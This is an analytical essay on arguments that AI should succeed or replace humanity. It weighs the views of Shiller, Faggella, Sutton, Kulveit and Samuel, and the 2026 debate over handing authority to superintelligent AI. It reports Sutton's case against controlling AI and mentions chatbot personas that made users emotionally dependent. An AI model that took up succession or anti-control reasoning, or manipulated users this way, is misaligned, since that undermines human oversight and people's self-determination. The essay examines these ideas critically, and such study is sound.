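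Some people will say that struggle and imperfection give life its depth. Shiller replies that designers could include as much of both as is good for a creature, and that evolution is unlikely to have found the right amount. Others would rather improve human beings. He thinks it would be easier to design new creatures, and points out that even perfected humans would need food and land. He answers the argument that humans add to the world's diversity by saying that artificial creatures could be far more varied, and that keeping a small number of people would be enough to preserve the species.

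That last concession greatly weakens the case for extinction. Suppose the Earth's resources can support either 10 billion people whose lives score 6 out of 10 or 20 billion machines whose lives score 9. Adding up well-being, which is only one way to compare the two, gives totals of 60 billion and 180 billion. If people kept 1 per cent of the resources, the total would be 178.8 billion, less than 1 per cent below the maximum. If machines spread into space, leaving people some room would reduce the total by an even smaller share, since less than a billionth of the Sun's light reaches the Earth. Shiller's argument is a much better reason to create happy machines than to end humanity, though on a crowded Earth it would still favour having far fewer people.

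*The Naivety of Transhumanists* (Crealectics, 2019), a short reply to Shiller, argues that humans have been improving their lives by becoming more artificial ever since they invented language and writing. This is true, and it shows that a way of life isn't bad just because it is artificial. But the people who learned to write still had human children, and Shiller wants people to stop having them.

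Faggella argues for what he calls a "worthy successor". On Twitter, he wrote that "dumb apes forever" would be a dumb ending for life on Earth. Vox reports that at a symposium he organised in New York in September 2025, he compared consciousness to a flame that may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe. He said humanity carries the flame now but may not be the best one to carry it. If AI could take it much further, and have kinds of experience and moral value we can't imagine, he thinks we should let it.

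Shiller mostly imagines creatures that enjoy the things people already value, but Faggella also includes kinds of value nobody has yet experienced. He has written of a being "above man as man is above rodents". Music has value even though rats can't appreciate it, so Faggella may be right that some goods are beyond our understanding. But people would then have no good way to tell a worthy successor from an impressive machine that experienced nothing. His torch metaphor also doesn't imply that anyone must disappear, since a torch can keep burning after it lights another.

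### What children inherit

The comparison between machines and children holds only in part, though it makes succession sound natural. Children inherit genes as well as culture. A baby is born able to feel pain and become attached to people, and whoever raises it can rely on this. A machine has only what its makers give it, on purpose or by accident. One AI company researcher told Samuel that he didn't mind if humans died out, because machines had learned from human text and the human spirit would in some sense live on.

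Today's language models inherit something from us by learning from human data, but Sutton expects future AI to learn from its own experience instead. If he is right, machine successors will inherit less from us. Moravec, in *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (1994), expected robots to develop in loose parallel with our evolution, until they learned as mammals do. But a machine could learn that way without caring about anything mammals care about.

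Sutton has also used the comparison to argue against control. "We don't treat our children as machines that must be controlled," he says in a statement that Kulveit quotes. He says we guide and teach them, and eventually they become their own beings. But parents do control small children, and give them more freedom as they learn what each child is like. This takes nearly twenty years, and for most of that time the child is weaker than the parents. A grown child then joins a society that can restrain it. A machine might become more powerful than its makers before they know what it is like. Still, Sutton is right that control can't be the whole answer if machines come to have interests of their own, just as it would be wrong to lock up a harmless adult child for life as a precaution.

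Machines can't consent to being created, just as children can't consent to being born. It matters more whether the parents agree. Couples decide to have children and leave their own property to them, whereas a few companies would produce machine heirs for everybody. Minsky asked how many "mind-children" we should make and who should decide what they are like, but he didn't answer. Kulveit objects that most people want their own children to inherit the future.

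Parents also don't have to die for their children to flourish. Minsky says in his article that natural selection may favour offspring that don't have to compete with living parents. He describes a species of octopus that stops eating after it spawns and starves to death, but goes on eating and lives twice as long if experimenters remove a certain gland. However, he suggests that humans evolved long lives because grandparents help to care for the young and teach them how to survive. He also rejects the argument that old people have to die to make way for new ideas.

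If Minsky was right about grandparents, his comparison supports a future in which people take pride in their machines and live alongside them, and it gives humanity no reason to disappear. Someone who thinks the Earth has room for either people or machines, but not both, needs an argument about competition, because calling the machines children doesn't show that.

### Machines that feel nothing or want the wrong things

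If the successors had no experiences, civilisation might keep growing with nobody left to enjoy it. There would be no better lives and no flame, so Shiller's and Faggella's arguments would fail.

Minsky dismissed this worry. He thought philosophers who deny that machines can feel were assuming "some magical spark that has no detectable properties". He predicted that if a machine kept trying new approaches when one failed, as people do, anyone watching would think it was conscious. But observers' impressions are a poor test of consciousness. Kulveit points out that some of the characters ChatGPT 4o played have already persuaded users to become emotionally dependent on them and to campaign for AI rights.

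Shiller has a better reason for thinking machines could be conscious. If an artificial mind behaves as we do because similar processes occur inside it, it probably has similar experiences, and we judge animals in much the same way. Chalmers's argument about replacing a brain part by part also supports the possibility of consciousness in machines that closely copy a brain. Neither argument helps much in deciding whether a machine that behaves like a person but works quite differently inside would be conscious.

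Shiller accepts that it is very reasonable to doubt whether we could ever know. But he points out that someone who objects only for this reason has no moral objection to replacement, and would have to change their mind if the doubt went away.

Conscious machines might also care nothing for what people value. Shiller avoids this problem by assuming that designers will be able to choose what the machines are like. But designers who can make wise and caring minds can also make obedient or ruthless ones, and customers may prefer those. Shiller also blames natural selection for human misery, and the same process would shape the machines that Moravec expected to settle space. By Shiller's reasoning, those machines might be no happier than we are, and if so, his argument would give us no reason to make way for them.

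Defenders of succession can reply that human values change too. People once accepted slavery, and few of us would want our ancestors to have fixed our morals. This is a good reason not to demand that successors agree with us about everything. But a shared biology has set limits on how much human generations disagree, and nobody knows how much of what we value depends on those limits.

### What living people could refuse

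A better life for someone else doesn't override the claims of people who are already alive. Another family isn't entitled to move into your house just because they would be happier there. Shiller agrees, which is why he rules out force. The objection applies mainly to the succession Moravec and Sutton expect, which would happen whether or not people agreed to it.

Kulveit says the main ways to bring about succession are force and trickery. Shiller's alternative, in which people gradually stop having children, isn't far-fetched, since birth rates in many countries have fallen below replacement level without anyone planning it. But without force, Shiller's proposal would probably shrink humanity rather than end it, because extinction would need everyone to take part. If 1 per cent of 8 billion people refused, and had enough children to replace themselves, 80 million people would remain.

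His principle is also supposed to protect the living, because it applies only when the harm to them is comparatively small. This protection is weaker than it sounds, since the benefits he has in mind could last as long as the successors do. Compared with millions of years of happiness, almost any harm to a few generations looks small, including the loss of their influence and of any human descendants.

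In November 2026 AI executives argued publicly about a smaller step than succession, handing some decisions over to AI. Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI* says Axios had reported a consensus among some Anthropic employees that humans should and will safely hand over authority to superintelligent AI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied holding this view. NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* quotes him as saying that we should never sacrifice "legitimacy or self-determination" for efficiency or security. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, had also written that people should not accept a "handover" of society.

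Amodei's principle applies even more strongly to succession. If people may govern themselves even when a machine would do it better, they may presumably also go on existing even when a machine would be happier. A critic argues in Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* that a legitimate democratic process would begin with the question of whether to build such powerful machines at all, and that nobody has voted for this. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Being Against Handoverism*, doubts that any AI company has a workable plan for building superintelligence without a handover, and the only acceptable alternative he knows of is not to build it. If he is right, the companies are choosing a handover for everyone while saying they oppose one.

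Kulveit also warns that replacing humanity might irreversibly destroy things we don't yet understand. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that the successors' lives would be three times as valuable as ours and a 20 per cent chance that they would feel nothing. Replacing people now has an expected value of 0.8 × 3 = 2.4, compared with 1 for carrying on as we are. If people first found out whether the machines were conscious, and kept humanity if they weren't, the expected value would be 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.6, minus whatever was lost by the delay. Waiting a century would lose very little of the value of a future that could last millions of years.

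The delay is risky because war or an engineered disease might wipe people out in the meantime and leave no intelligence on Earth, whereas machines might survive. This is one of the better reasons to want machines that could carry on without us, but it supports building them as a backup, which doesn't require people to step aside.

### Speciesism and value to someone

In 2015 Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, accused Elon Musk of "speciesism", which means giving a being's interests less weight just because of its species. According to Vox, Page thought we should let digital minds take over, and Musk disagreed. If a machine can suffer, ignoring its pain because it runs on silicon looks like the same kind of mistake as ignoring a person's pain because of their race. Faggella similarly objects to tying morality to "23 chromosomes".

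The accusation is fair if someone wants a human future only because humans are biological. But giving machines equal consideration doesn't require letting them replace us. Someone can care as much about a stranger's pain as a neighbour's without thinking that a happier stranger should take the neighbour's place. Musk could likewise have accepted that digital minds matter and still opposed their taking over.

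Samuel rejects the idea of ranking humans against their successors. She thinks there is no cosmic standpoint from which to judge them, because value is "always value to someone", and "we're valuable to us".

Samuel's argument leaves people free to prefer a human future, but it doesn't show that they should. The successors' lives would be valuable to the successors. Faggella is also human, and he values the flame. Samuel therefore has to explain whose values count when people disagree, and the obvious answer is some fair way of deciding together. That makes her position depend on consent as much as on a theory of value.

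Shiller would reply that our attachment to our species is a bias, like favouring our own sex or race. But not all partiality is like that. People often value a particular thing for itself, and not only for the amount of good it contains. Parents who wouldn't exchange their child for a happier one aren't prejudiced against the other child. A participant in the discussion of *Alignment and succession the ideology of successionism* imagines a forest with climbable trees, glowing mushrooms, wolves that never attack people and no biting insects. The participant would love such a forest but wouldn't want it to replace every existing one.

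Samuel doesn't think this means keeping humans exactly as they are. Farming changed our diet and reshaped our jaws, and she accepts that our descendants may look very different in a thousand or a million years. She thinks people need a new kind of humanism to decide which changes to accept and which to refuse.

### Why the idea appeals to people

Kulveit thinks belief in succession spreads because it relieves distress, whether or not succession would be good. Many people who build AI know the arguments that it could be catastrophic, but they also want to see themselves as good. Others dread extinction, grieve at the thought of becoming obsolete or want to be on the winning side. The danger also conflicts with the common expectation that technology makes life better. Believing that AI is humanity's rightful heir eases all these tensions, because the builders can then see themselves as heroes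 on the right side of history and the future as good.

In the first long comment under Kulveit's post, a reader objected that it is bad form to analyse opponents' psychology before answering their arguments, and that someone could write much the same post about people who worry about AI safety. Kulveit replied that he had similar concerns about belief in AI doom, and accepted that several examples would have been better.

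Kulveit says he is explaining why the belief that machines should succeed us spreads, not assessing whether it is true, though he considers it false and dangerous. If his explanation is right, the belief's popularity among AI researchers is poor evidence for it, because it would appeal to them whether or not it was true. The explanation doesn't refute the belief, however, and wouldn't affect the strength of Shiller's argument.

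The explanation is also hard to test. Kulveit expects the distress to be greatest among people close to AI development, and Samuel met people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI at Faggella's symposium. But people who choose to attend such an event are likely to be sympathetic already, and AI researchers may have thought about the question more than most people. Moravec was predicting succession in 1978, when no AI was powerful enough to make its builders feel guilty. This fits Kulveit's account only because he says that new ideologies mostly recombine old ideas, so distress might explain the idea's renewed popularity but not its origin.

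Kulveit also objects to the arguments themselves, saying that people often defend the modest claim that some form of succession might one day be desirable, then treat this as support for whatever form is likely to happen if nobody prevents it. Shiller's paper can support only the modest claim, because he assumes that people will be able to choose what their successors are like.

### Facts and values

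Evidence could in principle settle some of this dispute, because it depends partly on questions of fact: whether machines can be conscious, whether designers can give them good characters, whether machines would keep those characters under competition, and whether people could live safely beside them. If machines could not be conscious and designers could not give them good characters, Shiller and Faggella would, by their own standards, have to oppose succession. Sutton's abstract includes no such condition. He would have us welcome succession because it is the next step in the universe's development.

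If every answer were yes, Kulveit could still object that nobody had asked the people who were to disappear, and Samuel could object that a happier world without us isn't better for us. No experiment could settle this disagreement, because it is about values: whether a good future is one with as much well-being as possible, whoever has it, or one that the people already here have reason to want. The choice matters less for now, because nobody has yet shown that a machine is conscious or would stay kind once it was in charge. Even someone who accepts Shiller's whole argument therefore has no reason to let the machines of 2026 replace us.
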